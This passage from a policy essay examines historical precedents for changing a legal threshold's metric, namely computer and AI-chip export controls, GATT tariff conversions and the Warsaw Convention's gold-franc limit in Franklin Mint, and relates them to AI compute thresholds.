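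China, one of the limit's main targets, was not a Wassenaar member and so had no vote. Russia was a member but also a country of concern under the American rules, so it had little reason to object to a change that made computers easier to buy. The members' unanimous agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would readily accept a new AI metric that imposed duties on some of their own companies.

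### The 1998 act and the word "level"

Congress had written the old metric into a statute, which Wassenaar could not change. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, enacted in November 1997, requires exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. If Commerce or another department named in the act objects within ten days, the exporter needs a licence.

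Section 1211(d), as printed in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, allows the President to establish "a new composite theoretical performance level". He must first report to four congressional committees and then wait 60 days. The report must address whether other countries can supply computers with performance between the old and new levels, all militarily significant uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. Clinton (2001), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports*, used this power in the ordinary way to raise the level to 85,000 MTOPS.

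President Bush used it to change the metric. He sent Congress a report on 3 February 2006, and the new limit took effect 80 days later. Congress did not amend the act, which still refers to MTOPS, not APP. The Bureau addressed the statute in two sentences of the rule, explaining that the President must report to Congress before adjusting the composite theoretical performance level and that he had sent a report justifying 0.75 WT. In effect, the government treated setting a limit in the new metric as adjusting the level in the old one.

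A respectable argument supports that reading. The act sets its starting figure in MTOPS but then refers to "such other composite theoretical performance level" as the President may set, without repeating the unit. These sections also don't contain the CTP formula. APP, too, is theoretical because it uses peak rates, and composite in the sense that it adds up the performance of several processors. If Congress wanted the limit to keep up with technology, it would be odd to make the President keep using a measure that no longer worked.

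Critics have at least as good a case based on the act's wording. When Congress passed the act, exporters had been using a published formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) for six years, and legislators who use a technical term usually mean its technical sense. The act grants the power to set a new level, which suggests that the quantity measured stays the same. The Bureau also treated CTP and Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) as different quantities, defining them separately in the same regulations.

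The required report is also a difficulty because it must cover computers "between" the old level and the new one, which assumes that both are on a single scale. This was workable in 2006 because the change only released computers from control, so the ones in between were those above 190,000 MTOPS but not above 0.75 WT. If the new metric had released some computers and brought others under control, as a capability score would do with AI models, the President would have had no single range to report on.

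Some members of Congress had already tried to remove the metric by statute. A Senate bill of March 2001, summarised by Legilist (2001), would have repealed the act's use of MTOPS. The Congressional Research Service (2003) describes that bill and a House companion as repealing the licensing, notification and verification requirements altogether, which goes much further than changing a formula. A critic could cite the Senate bill as evidence that changing the metric needed new legislation, but neither bill settles what the President could do under the act as it stood.

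GAO reviewed the President's report against the three requirements and found that it did not fully meet any of them. GAO did not object that the President had used the wrong metric. The Defense Department thought it impractical to list every military use, and GAO pointed out that the government had never asked Congress to relax that requirement. The new limit stayed in force despite these faults.

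Later governments followed the same practice. When the United States raised the APP limit in 2016, it sent Congress a report under the 1998 act, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. President Trump's 2017 memorandum delegating the reporting duty to the Commerce Department refers simply to "levels" for prior notification. No court appears to have ruled on the point. The exporters who might have sued had no reason to, because they had benefited from the change.

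Congress thus had notice of the new metric, but it consented only by not passing a law to stop it. Such a law would have needed the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The European Parliament has a stronger position under the AI Act, because it can block a delegated act by its own vote. The 2006 precedent shows that a government can use a power over a threshold's level to replace its metric without being stopped. It is weaker evidence that the law allowed the change, because nobody tested that reading of the power in court.

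### Chip export rules since 2022

APP is poorly suited to AI chips because it ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which officials removed from the formula in 2006. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so by 2022 these short operations were the ones officials most wanted to count. In October of that year, the Bureau introduced a separate control for advanced chips going to China. For each length of number a chip could process, the control multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits, and it used the highest result.

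A chip needed a licence if this figure was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a figure of 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 fell outside the control, although it was nearly as useful for many kinds of AI work.

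In October 2023 the Bureau kept the threshold at 4,800, now calling the measure total processing performance, but dropped the condition on data exchange. The rule therefore covered more chips, as the Bureau intended, and the A800 needed an export licence.

The Bureau also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a total as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. This stops a manufacturer from escaping the control by dividing a large chip into a few small ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. A chip a third of that size with the same density would have a total of 1,664 and still be covered, but one a quarter of the size would have a total of 1,248 and would not. A second tier covers some less powerful chips, including those with a total of at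 least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 was just below the second tier. Its fast memory made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. This added new metrics for one company without first changing the published thresholds. The government later allowed sales to resume under licence.

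A January 2026 rule used memory bandwidth for the opposite purpose, to make licences easier to get. Officials can consider licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them, if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule did not change the thresholds for needing a licence.

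The United States adopted these chip controls on its own authority, without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2006 it had presented weighted teraflops as a better measure of the computers it already wanted to control. In 2023 it changed the metric because companies had designed chips to fit just below the old threshold, and setting the new threshold at an equivalent level would have defeated the purpose.

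## Tariff bindings and the change from a duty per unit to a percentage of value

Nobody challenged the change from MTOPS to weighted teraflops in court, but governments have disputed changes of metric in trade agreements since the 1950s, and some of those disputes ended in rulings. In *Argentina* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body considered customs duties that Argentina had promised to limit in one metric but charged in another.

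Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, each member government has a schedule listing products and the highest duty it may charge on each. Trade lawyers call this ceiling a binding. Article II allows a government to charge less than the binding but not more. Cuba argued in 1949 that even a reduction needed every member's consent, because the schedules are part of the treaty, but the members jointly ruled that it did not.

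### Duties per unit and duties by value

A specific duty is a sum of money per unit, such as $2 per shirt, while an ad valorem duty is a percentage of the import's value. A duty of $2 per shirt equals a duty of 20 per cent only if the shirt costs $10.

| Price of the shirt | Specific duty of $2, as a share of the price | Ad valorem duty of 20 per cent, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40 per cent | $1 |
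| $10 | 20 per cent | $2 |
| $20 | 10 per cent | $4 |

A specific duty *s* on a good with price *p* equals an ad valorem rate of *s/p*, so it matches a given rate *r* only at the price *s/r*. A government that replaces a binding of $2 per shirt with one of 20 per cent may charge twice as much as before on a $20 shirt but only half as much on a $5 shirt. A lower percentage would not solve the problem, because any percentage above zero allows a duty of more than $2 on a sufficiently expensive shirt. At 10 per cent, for example, the duty on a $30 shirt could be $3. If a government instead replaces a 20 per cent binding with a specific one, the new duty will exceed 20 per cent of the price of any sufficiently cheap shirt.

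Inflation makes the choice of price more contentious. If the price of a typical shirt rises from $10 to $20, a $2 duty falls from 20 to 10 per cent of the price, and domestic shirt makers lose half their protection. Their government would want to convert the binding to 20 per cent, based on the old price, while exporters would insist on 10 per cent, based on the current one. Both could claim to be preserving the original bargain, much as regulators could defend either lowering or raising a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as algorithms improve.

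### Turkey's request to convert its schedule

In 1954 Turkey asked to restate the specific duties in its schedule as percentages. A working party of member governments found nothing in GATT that allowed a government to make this change to its concessions, the bindings it had granted in negotiations. According to the WTO's *Article II Schedules of Concessions*, a chapter of its guide to GATT practice, the working party reasoned that such a change "could in some circumstances adversely affect the value of the concessions" to other members. The working party did not first ask whether Turkey's proposed percentages were too high before concluding that a government could convert specific duties into percentages only through a procedure for modifying concessions. The members adopted its report on 20 December 1954.

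Other governments got similar answers. In 1953, Greece wanted to add a minimum percentage to some of its specific duties, and the members told it to negotiate with the countries affected. In 1958, Norway proposed a simpler procedure for converting its duties, but a working party held that the ordinary procedure applied.

Austria had a better case because it had reserved the right in its schedule to change certain specific duties into percentages. It then asked to keep each old duty as a minimum, so that an importer would pay whichever was higher. A working party found that this would modify Austria's obligations and required negotiation. The other members had agreed in advance to let Austria replace one metric with the other, but not to let it use both and collect the larger amount. The same question could arise if a body with the power to "update" an AI threshold added a capability score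 without removing the compute figure.

### Renegotiating a binding under Article XXVIII

Article XXVIII of GATT contains the procedure for modifying concessions, which is easier to complete than an ordinary treaty amendment because most members don't take part. As the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules* explains, a government can use the procedure at the start of each three-year period, or during the period if it reserved the right beforehand. In special circumstances, the members can authorise negotiations at any time.

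The government must seek agreement with the country to which it first granted the binding and with any country that has a "principal supplying interest", which usually means the largest supplier. It must also consult countries with a "substantial interest". GATT does not define that term exactly, but members have generally looked for a market share of about 10 per cent. The drafters restricted the group in 1947 because a country with only a remote interest in a product might otherwise hold up the change. Under an understanding that came with the creation of the WTO, the country whose total exports depend most on the affected trade also has a right to negotiate, even if other countries sell more.

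A government that wants to raise a binding normally offers compensation by lowering bindings on other products. The negotiators must try to keep the general level of concessions at least as favourable to trade as before. If they cannot agree, the government may usually raise the binding anyway, but the countries with a principal or substantial interest may then withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" they had negotiated with it. They have six months to act and must give 30 days' notice. Under the special-circumstances route, the members can also block the change if they find that the government has unreasonably failed to offer adequate compensation.

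An affected country has less power than Microsoft had over the AGI clause, because it generally cannot refuse the change. It can make the change costly by withdrawing concessions of its own, but only in proportion to what it loses, since the drafters did not want withdrawals to serve as punishment. A country that withdraws a concession must raise its duty on that product for all members, not just for the one that provoked it, so the dispute may also hurt countries that had no part in it.

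The members have agreed in advance how to calculate compensation in one case, when a government replaces an unlimited binding with a tariff quota, which applies the low duty only up to a certain quantity. Negotiators make two forecasts of imports and use the higher one. The first adds 10 per cent, or the annual growth rate if that is higher, to the average of the last three years. The second adds 10 per cent to the latest year's imports. The government owes compensation for the amount by which the higher forecast exceeds the quota. Suppose that imports averaged 100,000 tonnes over the three years, grew by 5 per cent a year and reached 105,000 tonnes in the latest year. The forecasts are then 110,000 and 115,500 tonnes. With a quota of 100,000 tonnes, the government owes compensation for 15,500 tonnes, although only 5,000 tonnes of the latest year's imports exceeded the quota. The formula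 therefore compensates exporters for some of the growth they could have expected under the old metric.

### Which prices to use in the conversion

In December 1974 the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, announced that they wanted to convert their specific duties on unwrought lead and zinc into percentages. They agreed with Australia on 3.5 per cent for both metals, but Canada did not accept that figure for zinc. The Communities introduced the new rates anyway on 1 January 1976. In May, Canada announced that it would withdraw concessions covering as much trade as its average annual zinc exports to the Communities.

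A GATT panel examined the dispute in 1978. Both sides accepted that Article XXVIII applied, but there was no clear precedent for which years' prices to use when converting a duty per unit to a percentage of value. According to the WTO, the panel chose the latest three years with usable statistics, 1972 to 1974, to even out price cycles and chance events. It used the average value of zinc from all countries, not just Canada, because suppliers with different prices would otherwise each need their own rate. On those figures, the old duty equalled 2.64 per cent. The panel held that the Communities should have set the new binding at that level or at the nearest half-point, 2.5 per cent, and that Canada was entitled to withdraw concessions.

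The Communities' new rate of 3.5 per cent was about a third too high, since the panel's figure was 2.64 per cent. The old duty would have equalled 3.5 per cent only if average prices had been about a quarter lower, so the choice of years matters a great deal for a metal with volatile prices. The panel's figure preserved only the average duty. At 2.64 per cent, the duty on a shipment of unusually expensive zinc would be higher than before, and the duty on a cheap one would be lower. The panel could accept this because Article XXVIII protects a "general level" of concessions, not the duty on each shipment.

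An ad valorem duty also requires a rule for valuing goods. Customs officers applying a 20 per cent duty to an import price of $10 collect $2, but they collect $3 if they instead use the $15 price of a similar domestic product. Article II therefore prohibits a government from changing its valuation method in a way that reduces the value of a concession.

The United States used domestic prices to calculate the duty on some products until it agreed to stop in the trade negotiations of the 1970s. One of these products was vitamin B12, which exporters sold in a grade for animal feed and a purer one for medicines. Both had the same bound rate, but American officials assigned the feed grade a lower value, so the duty on it was lower in practice. To replace the old method, the United States calculated a single rate from the average duty it had collected on both grades, weighted by trade. If the effective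 rates had been 8 and 20 per cent, with equal trade in each grade, the new rate would have been 14 per cent. Exporters of the feed grade would have paid more and exporters of the medical grade less, although total revenue would have stayed the same.

A panel accepted this method in 1982. It found that the United States did not have to preserve the difference between the grades, as long as the conversion was neutral and involved no arbitrary increase. The case is a limited precedent, because the United States had reserved the right to adjust the rate if it gave up the old valuation method. According to the WTO, several governments also objected to using such averages in later conversions. They had reason to object, because an average can be neutral for the country collecting the duty and still take protection away from an individual exporter.

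### Argentina's minimum duties

Argentina bound most of its duties at 35 per cent from January 1995. It kept charging the minimum specific duties it already had on clothing, textiles and footwear. For each category of goods, officials chose a representative international price and multiplied it by 35 per cent, or by a lower rate where Argentina charged one. Customs officers then collected this fixed sum or the percentage duty, whichever was higher.

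The United States complained, and a WTO panel ruled in 1997 that Argentina had broken Article II by using a type of duty that was not in its schedule. Under the panel's reasoning, the United States did not need to prove that any import had been charged more than 35 per cent. The panel relied heavily on earlier GATT practice, including the Turkish report, and argued that changing the type of duty made schedules less stable and predictable.

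Argentina appealed, arguing that a binding limits the level of protection and leaves governments free to choose the type of duty. The European Communities, a third party in the case, largely agreed. In their view, a schedule names a type of duty only because the maximum has to be calculated on some basis. The United States replied that other governments had used the negotiations to reserve the right to charge both types, and that Argentina wanted the same right without having negotiated for it.

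The WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning but still ruled against Argentina. It found nothing in the relevant sentence of Article II about the type of duty, and it read a binding as an upper limit on the amount of duty. A different type of duty breaks the commitment only "to the extent that it results" in charges above that limit.

Suppose that the representative price of a coat is $100 and Argentina applies a rate of 20 per cent, so the minimum duty is $20. On a coat that costs $80, that duty is 25 per cent, which is within the 35 per cent binding. On a coat that costs $50, it is 40 per cent, which breaches the binding. The duty equals 35 per cent at a price of $20 ÷ 0.35, or about $57, and exceeds it at any lower price. In general, this break-even price is *rP/b*, where *P* is the representative price, *r* is the applied rate and *b* is the binding. When Argentina applied the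 full 35 per cent, the duty on every coat below the representative price exceeded the binding. A lower rate reduced the break-even price, but the duty on the cheapest coats would still have exceeded the binding.

That reasoning allowed the Appellate Body to find a breach in every category of textiles and clothing, although the United States had presented evidence on only about 120 of roughly 940. Argentina claimed that average duties across all the categories were within the binding, but this did not help it because duties on goods below the break-even price were still too high. As the European Communities argued, Article II protects each import separately, so a government cannot offset an excessive duty on one import by charging less on another.

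Argentina could have avoided the breach by capping its minimum duty in law at 35 per cent of a good's value. The duty on the $50 coat would then have been $17.50 instead of $20. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government could use a different type of duty with such a ceiling and stay within its binding. Argentina argued before the panel that it already had a ceiling, because importers could challenge excessive duties and its courts gave treaties precedence over ordinary law. The panel did not accept this, and Argentina did not appeal that point.

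### Whether the Turkish and Argentine decisions conflict

A change of metric required negotiation in the Turkish case but not in the Argentine one, which can be explained by what each government changed. Turkey wanted to replace the ceiling in its schedule, whereas Argentina kept its ceiling of 35 per cent and only its method of charging below that ceiling was in dispute. If a government caps a new type of duty at the maximum set in the old metric, exporters keep all their protection, so it is reasonable to allow the change without negotiation. Rewriting the schedule removes the old maximum and may leave some exporters paying more, so it is reasonable to require negotiation first. The Appellate Body also pointed out that the Turkish report had not addressed whether changing the type of duty would in itself breach Article II.

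A 1984 panel ruling on newsprint is harder to reconcile with the Argentine decision. The panel remarked that members had to renegotiate even "purely formal changes" in a schedule, such as converting a duty per unit to a percentage of value without increasing protection. The Appellate Body gave this remark little weight because the newsprint case was about a quota. But the remark concerned changes to the schedule itself. A government can therefore follow both decisions if it changes how it charges duties without negotiating, but negotiates before it changes the binding.

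The newsprint case also bears on what it means to keep a commitment at the same level. The European Communities had promised to admit 1.5 million tonnes of newsprint a year duty-free. From 1984, under separate agreements, they admitted all newsprint from the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) duty-free. EFTA was a group of neighbouring countries that had used part of the quota. The Communities then opened a quota of only 500,000 tonnes for everyone else. Canada, the largest of the remaining suppliers, complained. The panel held that the Communities had changed their commitment without negotiating, although the text of their schedule stayed the same.

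It also found that the original quota had become much more valuable to Canada, because EFTA suppliers no longer competed for it. The Communities could therefore negotiate some reduction without offering compensation. They were partly right about the substance but still had to follow the procedure. The case is a useful answer to a government that wants to skip negotiations because it believes its new metric is equivalent to the old one. If the metrics are equivalent, the government should have to concede little in the negotiations.

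The Argentine decision suggests that a state in a treaty with a compute threshold could adopt a capability score in its domestic law without asking its partners, as long as every model above 10^25 FLOP was still subject to the duties the treaty required. This condition would correspond to the cap that Argentina lacked, except that the treaty would set a minimum level of regulation instead of a maximum tax. A state that relied only on the score from Hobbhahn and colleagues could breach the treaty by exempting Llama 3.1 405B, and regulating DeepSeek-V3 instead would not make up for it. The analogy depends on the treaty's wording, since the parties might have promised to use a common measurement as well as to regulate certain models.

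### Corrections, new classifications and the right to object

In March 1980, GATT members agreed on a separate procedure for purely formal changes to a schedule. They called these changes rectifications, which alter the wording or arrangement of a schedule but not the scope of any concession, and distinguished them from modifications, which record a change in a concession after the proper negotiations. In either case, the government sends a draft to the head of the organisation, who circulates it to all members. The draft becomes official if no member objects within three months. A member can object to a modification on the ground that the draft does not match what the negotiators agreed, and to a rectification on the ground that it is not purely formal.

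Any member can object to a formal correction, including one that sells none of the product. According to a GATT secretariat note quoted by the WTO, a member that has not agreed to the changes can block the official text indefinitely. More governments can therefore hold up a correction than can demand negotiations over a real change. This safeguard makes sense because a government that calls its change a correction is asking to avoid compensating other members. Converting a specific duty into a percentage would rarely qualify as a correction, since it raises the maximum duty at some prices.

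The members had to apply this distinction to thousands of products in the 1980s, when they adopted a common classification of goods called the Harmonized System. A new classification can change which rate applies to a product, even though the duty's metric stays the same. Splitting one product line into several with the same rate leaves every duty unchanged, but merging a line bound at 5 per cent with one bound at 15 per cent raises the duty on some goods unless the new rate is 5 per cent or lower. The members decided in 1983 that existing bindings should stay the same unless this made a national tariff too complicated, and that a government might have to renegotiate when it merged lines.

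In 1991, governments agreed on a faster procedure for later updates of the classification. Each government sorts its own changes into those it thinks alter a concession and those it thinks do not. The others then have 90 days to dispute the sorting or ask for negotiations. The paperwork still took years. By October 1994, nearly all members were using the Harmonized System at their borders, but of the 84 with schedules, only 25 and the European Communities had an official schedule that matched it.

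A country can also change the metric by reclassifying a product. Greece had bound its duty on "gramophone records" at a fixed sum per kilogram. When long-playing records arrived, it taxed them at a percentage of their value instead, arguing that they were a new product made of a different material. A kilogram of the new records was presumably worth more, which would explain why Greece preferred a percentage. Germany complained in 1956, and a group of experts found that the binding covered the new records because Greece had not limited it to any particular kind. The two governments later settled the matter between themselves.

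### Adjusting duties when a currency loses value

Another weakness of specific duties is that they depend on the value of the currency in which they are stated. Suppose a country charges 10 crowns on an import that costs 100 crowns, and its currency then loses a quarter of its value. The same import now costs 133 crowns, and the duty falls from 10 to 7.5 per cent of its price. Article II lets a country raise its specific duties to make up for a depreciation of more than 20 per cent if the members jointly agree that this would not impair any concession. The members approved nine such requests between 1950 and 1975.

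The article measured depreciation against a currency's par value, the official exchange rate that each country registered with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). By the mid-1950s this was a problem for Canada, whose actual exchange rate floated. The members agreed to amend the wording, but the amendment needed every member's acceptance and never took effect. In 1978 the IMF changed its rules and stopped requiring countries to maintain par values.

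A working party concluded that governments still had the right to adjust their duties and that only the method had to change. In January 1980 the members adopted guidelines under which the IMF calculates depreciation differently. The members normally treat a request to adjust duties as approved if the calculated depreciation is above 20 per cent, the depreciation is consistent with the IMF's rules, and no member claims within 60 days that the increase would impair a concession. They replaced the metric by joint decision after failing to do so by amendment. This was easier than Turkey's conversion of its schedule because the article already required their joint approval for each adjustment, and any member could still object to a particular increase.

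## Airline liability limits and the change from gold francs to Special Drawing Rights

The end of official gold prices in the 1970s also made it unclear how much an airline owed for lost cargo. Governments had set the maximum payment in gold in the Warsaw Convention of 1929, a treaty on international air transport that more than 120 countries eventually joined. In 1975 they agreed on a replacement for gold, but it did not take effect until 1998. In the meantime, national governments and judges had to choose how to convert the gold limit into money.

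### Why governments chose gold

Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline that lost cargo was liable unless it could show that it had taken all necessary precautions. In return, Article 22 limited its liability to 250 francs per kilogram. A sender who wanted more protection could declare a higher value in advance and pay an extra charge. Article 23 voided any contract term that set a lower limit, so the figure protected senders as well as airlines.

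Article 22 defined each of these francs as 65.5 milligrams of gold that was 90 per cent pure, so 250 of them contained about 14.74 grams of pure gold, or 0.474 of a troy ounce, the unit in which traders price gold. Lawyers call such a provision a gold clause, and its usual purpose is to stop a debtor from paying in money that has lost its value. Article 22 allowed conversion into any national currency "in round figures" but gave no exchange rate.

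The U.S. Supreme Court later examined the minutes of the 1929 conference. France had returned its currency to gold in 1928, at a fifth of its pre-war value, and wanted the treaty to refer to the French franc. The Swiss delegate objected that France could then change everyone's limit by changing its own law. The French delegate thought this worry excessive for a treaty meant to last a few years, but he gave way. Airlines reported that the declared value of cargo in 1928 had averaged about 130 francs per kilogram. France proposed a limit of 100 francs per kilogram and Germany proposed 250, which the conference chose.

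### The end of official gold prices and the 1975 protocols

While the US government fixed the price of gold, officials could convert the limit into dollars by simple arithmetic. At $35 an ounce, the official price from 1934, the limit was about $7.50 per pound of cargo. Congress approved increases in the gold price to $38 in 1972 and $42.22 in 1973, and each time the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which then regulated American air transport, raised the dollar limit to match. The last increase brought it to $20 per kilogram, or $9.07 per pound.

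By then the official price of gold no longer reflected its market price. In 1968 the main Western central banks had stopped supplying gold to private buyers, and the market price rose. On 31 March 1978 an ounce was worth $42.22 at the official price and about $182 on the market. The next day the IMF abolished official gold prices, and Congress's repeal of the US official price took effect.

The IMF replaced gold as its unit of account with the Special Drawing Right (SDR), a reserve asset it had created for central banks in 1969. One SDR was originally worth a thirty-fifth of an ounce of gold. Since 1974 the IMF has calculated its value by adding up fixed amounts of several major currencies at current exchange rates. It used sixteen currencies at first and five from 1981. If a currency that makes up a fifth of the total loses 10 per cent against the others, the SDR loses only about 2 per cent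 against them.

The Warsaw countries anticipated the problem and drafted four protocols at Montreal in September 1975. Protocol No. 4 replaced the limit of 250 gold francs per kilogram with 17 SDR. At the SDR's original value in gold, 250 francs equalled 16.58 SDR, so the conversion was at the time almost purely a change of unit, with the limit rounded up by 2.5 per cent.

The protocol bound only countries that ratified it, and it did not get the thirty ratifications it needed to take effect until 1998. The United States signed it, but in March 1983 the Senate voted 50 to 42 in favour, twelve votes short of the required two-thirds majority. Opponents objected mainly to the passenger compensation limits in a companion protocol. The new cargo metric was not especially controversial, but the Senate voted on it as part of a package.

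### Four conversions for one lost shipment

In March 1979 the Franklin Mint, an American company that made collectors' coins, sent four packages weighing 714 pounds from Philadelphia to London with Trans World Airlines (TWA). The freight charge was $544.96. TWA lost the packages. TWA's lawyer told the court they held gold coins, while the Franklin Mint's lawyer described the contents as dies for stamping silver ones, according to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transworld Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corporation* (1983). The Franklin Mint had declared a customs value of about $67,000 but no special value for carriage, because it had its own insurance. It sued for $250,000.

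TWA accepted that it was liable, so the parties disputed only how to convert the liability limit into dollars. They put forward four methods, each of which a government or court had already adopted. The table shows the limit each method produces for this shipment. The last two amounts assume an exchange rate of about 4.3 francs to the dollar and a gold price of about $240 an ounce, roughly the market rates in March 1979.

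| Conversion | Limit for 714 pounds | Who had used it by 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Last official gold price, $42.22 an ounce | $6,476 | The CAB; a Spanish court |
| 17 SDR per kilogram | About $7,080 | The governments of Britain, Canada, Italy, South Africa and Sweden; Austrian courts |
| 250 ordinary French francs per kilogram | About $19,000 | Two French courts |
| Market price of gold | About $37,000 | Courts in Greece, India and Texas |

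Estimates of the liability limit at the market price of gold varied widely. TWA's lawyer put it at about ten times $6,500, or $65,000, using a gold price of $420 an ounce. The Franklin Mint's lawyer put it at about $80,000, which implies a gold price of more than $520. Gold did not reach either price until months after the shipment. The appeal court mentioned a limit of over $400,000, which would have required gold at about $2,600 an ounce. The government knew of no basis for that figure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* (1983).

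The limit could also be converted to SDRs in two ways. TWA proposed using the number of SDRs that equalled the gold limit on the last day of official gold prices, about 16.2 per kilogram. The limit would then have been about $6,740 instead of $7,080. The difference is small, but it shows that choosing a new metric did not settle the level of the limit.

Stern (1983) warned in *The Warsaw Convention's Limitation on Liability* that these differences would encourage claimants to sue wherever the conversion gave the highest limit. The delegates of 1929 had wanted a uniform limit, but fifty years later the treaty's limit was almost six times as high in one country as in another.

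### The appeal court's refusal to choose

The trial judge found the SDR the most persuasive choice but followed the CAB and awarded $6,475.98. On appeal, Judge Winter found a "devastating argument" against every option (*Franklin Mint Corporation v. Trans World Airlines, Inc*, 1982). Congress had repealed the official price of gold, and the market price depended on supply and demand. A single government controlled the ordinary franc, which is what the Swiss delegate had feared. The Senate had not approved the SDR, and the IMF had changed how it calculated the SDR three times in seven years.

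Winter pointed out that the CAB was inconsistent in refusing to use the SDR because the Senate had not approved it, while still using a gold price that Congress had abolished. In his view, a court that picked a new metric would be making a policy choice that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. He therefore held that American courts could no longer enforce the limit. To give airlines time to adjust, he made the ruling apply only to losses from 60 days after it took effect, so the Franklin Mint still got only $6,475.98.

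This was a careful view of what judges may do, but without a limit, airlines would owe the full value of whatever they lost. As the U.S. Department of Justice argued, that was the one outcome the governments that wrote Article 22 could not have wanted. The department asked the Supreme Court to imagine two identical 100-pound cargoes, with judgment for one on 31 March 1978 and for the other a day later. The first owner could recover at most $907. Nothing in the repeal suggested that Congress wanted the second to recover a different amount.

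### The Supreme Court's reasons for keeping $9.07

The U.S. Supreme Court kept the limit at $9.07 per pound in *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Franklin Mint Corp.* (1984), by eight votes to one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion first held that Congress had not ended the limit by repealing the official price of gold. Congress had not mentioned the Warsaw Convention, and American courts do not treat silence as a decision to abandon a treaty.

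The U.S. Supreme Court then considered whether the CAB could keep using $42.22. It reasoned that Article 22 let each country convert the limit without prescribing a method, and that Congress had given this task to the CAB. The Court would therefore overrule the CAB only if its figure conflicted with American law or the purposes of the treaty. It thought the drafters had wanted liability to be limited, and the limit to be stable and the same everywhere. Using the market price of gold would have made the limit unstable, since that price moved between about $490 and $850 in the first four months of 1980 alone. A fixed $9.07 was predictable, and it was close to the 17 SDR that many other countries used or intended to use.

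The majority also relied on how governments had behaved. Between 1968 and 1978, governments uniformly accepted official gold prices for converting the limit, even though the market price rose as high as $200 an ounce. They also let inflation reduce the limit's real value. The limit for a lost 44-pound suitcase rose from $330 in 1934 to $400 in 1974, when it would have taken $1,215 to match the buying power of the original $330. The majority argued that parties who tolerated this could not have understood the treaty to promise the market value of gold. It conceded that the CAB might eventually have to adjust the dollar figure to keep it in line with other countries.

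### Justice Stevens's dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens accused the majority of rewriting the treaty. He read Article 22 as setting the limit at an amount of gold, which had to be converted into dollars at the gold's value. A statute had once fixed that value, but after its repeal the market determined it. He concluded that the $9.07 limit was lower than the treaty allowed, so Article 23 made it void and the CAB had no power to approve it.

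He had good historical evidence that lawyers in 1929 understood gold clauses this way. Three months before the Warsaw conference, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, had ruled on loans that Serbia and Brazil had promised to repay in gold francs. It held that the lenders were entitled to the gold value even if nobody had foreseen the fall of the paper franc. If exchange rates could not establish that value, a court could use the price of gold bullion. The delegates at Warsaw then wrote an even more explicit clause, which specified the weight and purity of the gold in each franc.

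Stevens also disputed the majority's account of the treaty's purposes. He argued that any conversion would set some limit, and that the market price of gold was uniform across the world, as the majority admitted. Unlike the dollar, gold had at least kept its value since 1929. He accepted that a fixed dollar amount was more predictable, but thought insurers could cope with a gold price that newspapers printed every day. If the purposes were all that mattered, he added, the judges could just as well have doubled the average declared value of cargo, much as the delegates had done.

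He thought that if gold no longer worked, the parties should amend the treaty. Of the airlines, he wrote, "Today, their attorneys win the battle that their lobbyists lost." They had asked the Senate to approve the SDR and had failed, and now the court was giving them almost the same limit.

Stevens has the better argument on the wording. The majority replaced a weight of gold with a sum in dollars, which is hard to call interpretation rather than amendment. Its evidence from the years before 1978 is also weaker than it looks, because governments were then following a price that the law still fixed. But his reading has a serious drawback. At the market price of $182, the limit for the second of the Justice Department's two cargoes would have been about $3,900, more than four times the $907 that applied the day before. No government had asked for such an increase, and in 1975 the parties had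 chosen a replacement that kept the old level almost exactly.

Both sides claimed to be faithful to the treaty. The majority kept the level, measured in money, and gave up the metric, while Stevens kept the metric and accepted a much higher level. The parties to an AI treaty could face the same choice if they named a benchmark that its publisher later withdrew. A regulator could keep the list of models that the last valid scores had covered, or it could apply the nearest surviving test and accept a different covered set.

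Clearer wording might not have prevented the dispute. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, a justice asked TWA's lawyer what a court should do if a treaty had unambiguously chosen the free market price of gold and that price had then moved unexpectedly. The lawyer answered that he would still use the last official price, because it served the drafters' intent. On that view, negotiators cannot bind a later court to a metric even by naming it plainly. The majority did not go that far, since it relied on the freedom that Article 22 left to each country.

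The other parties to the Warsaw Convention never voted on the American conversion. Several governments had complained about the appeals court's ruling, but the Justice Department knew of none that objected to $9.07. Their silence on the figure was fairly good evidence of consent, because foreign airlines and their customers had a direct interest in the amount and their governments were following the litigation.

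### The 1999 convention and its inflation reviews

The limit of $9.07 per pound lasted until Protocol No. 4 took effect for the United States in March 1999. Consumer prices there had more than tripled since 1974. The protocol did not make up for this, because it kept the limit of 17 SDR agreed in 1975. An SDR protects a creditor when one currency falls against the others, but not when they all lose purchasing power together.

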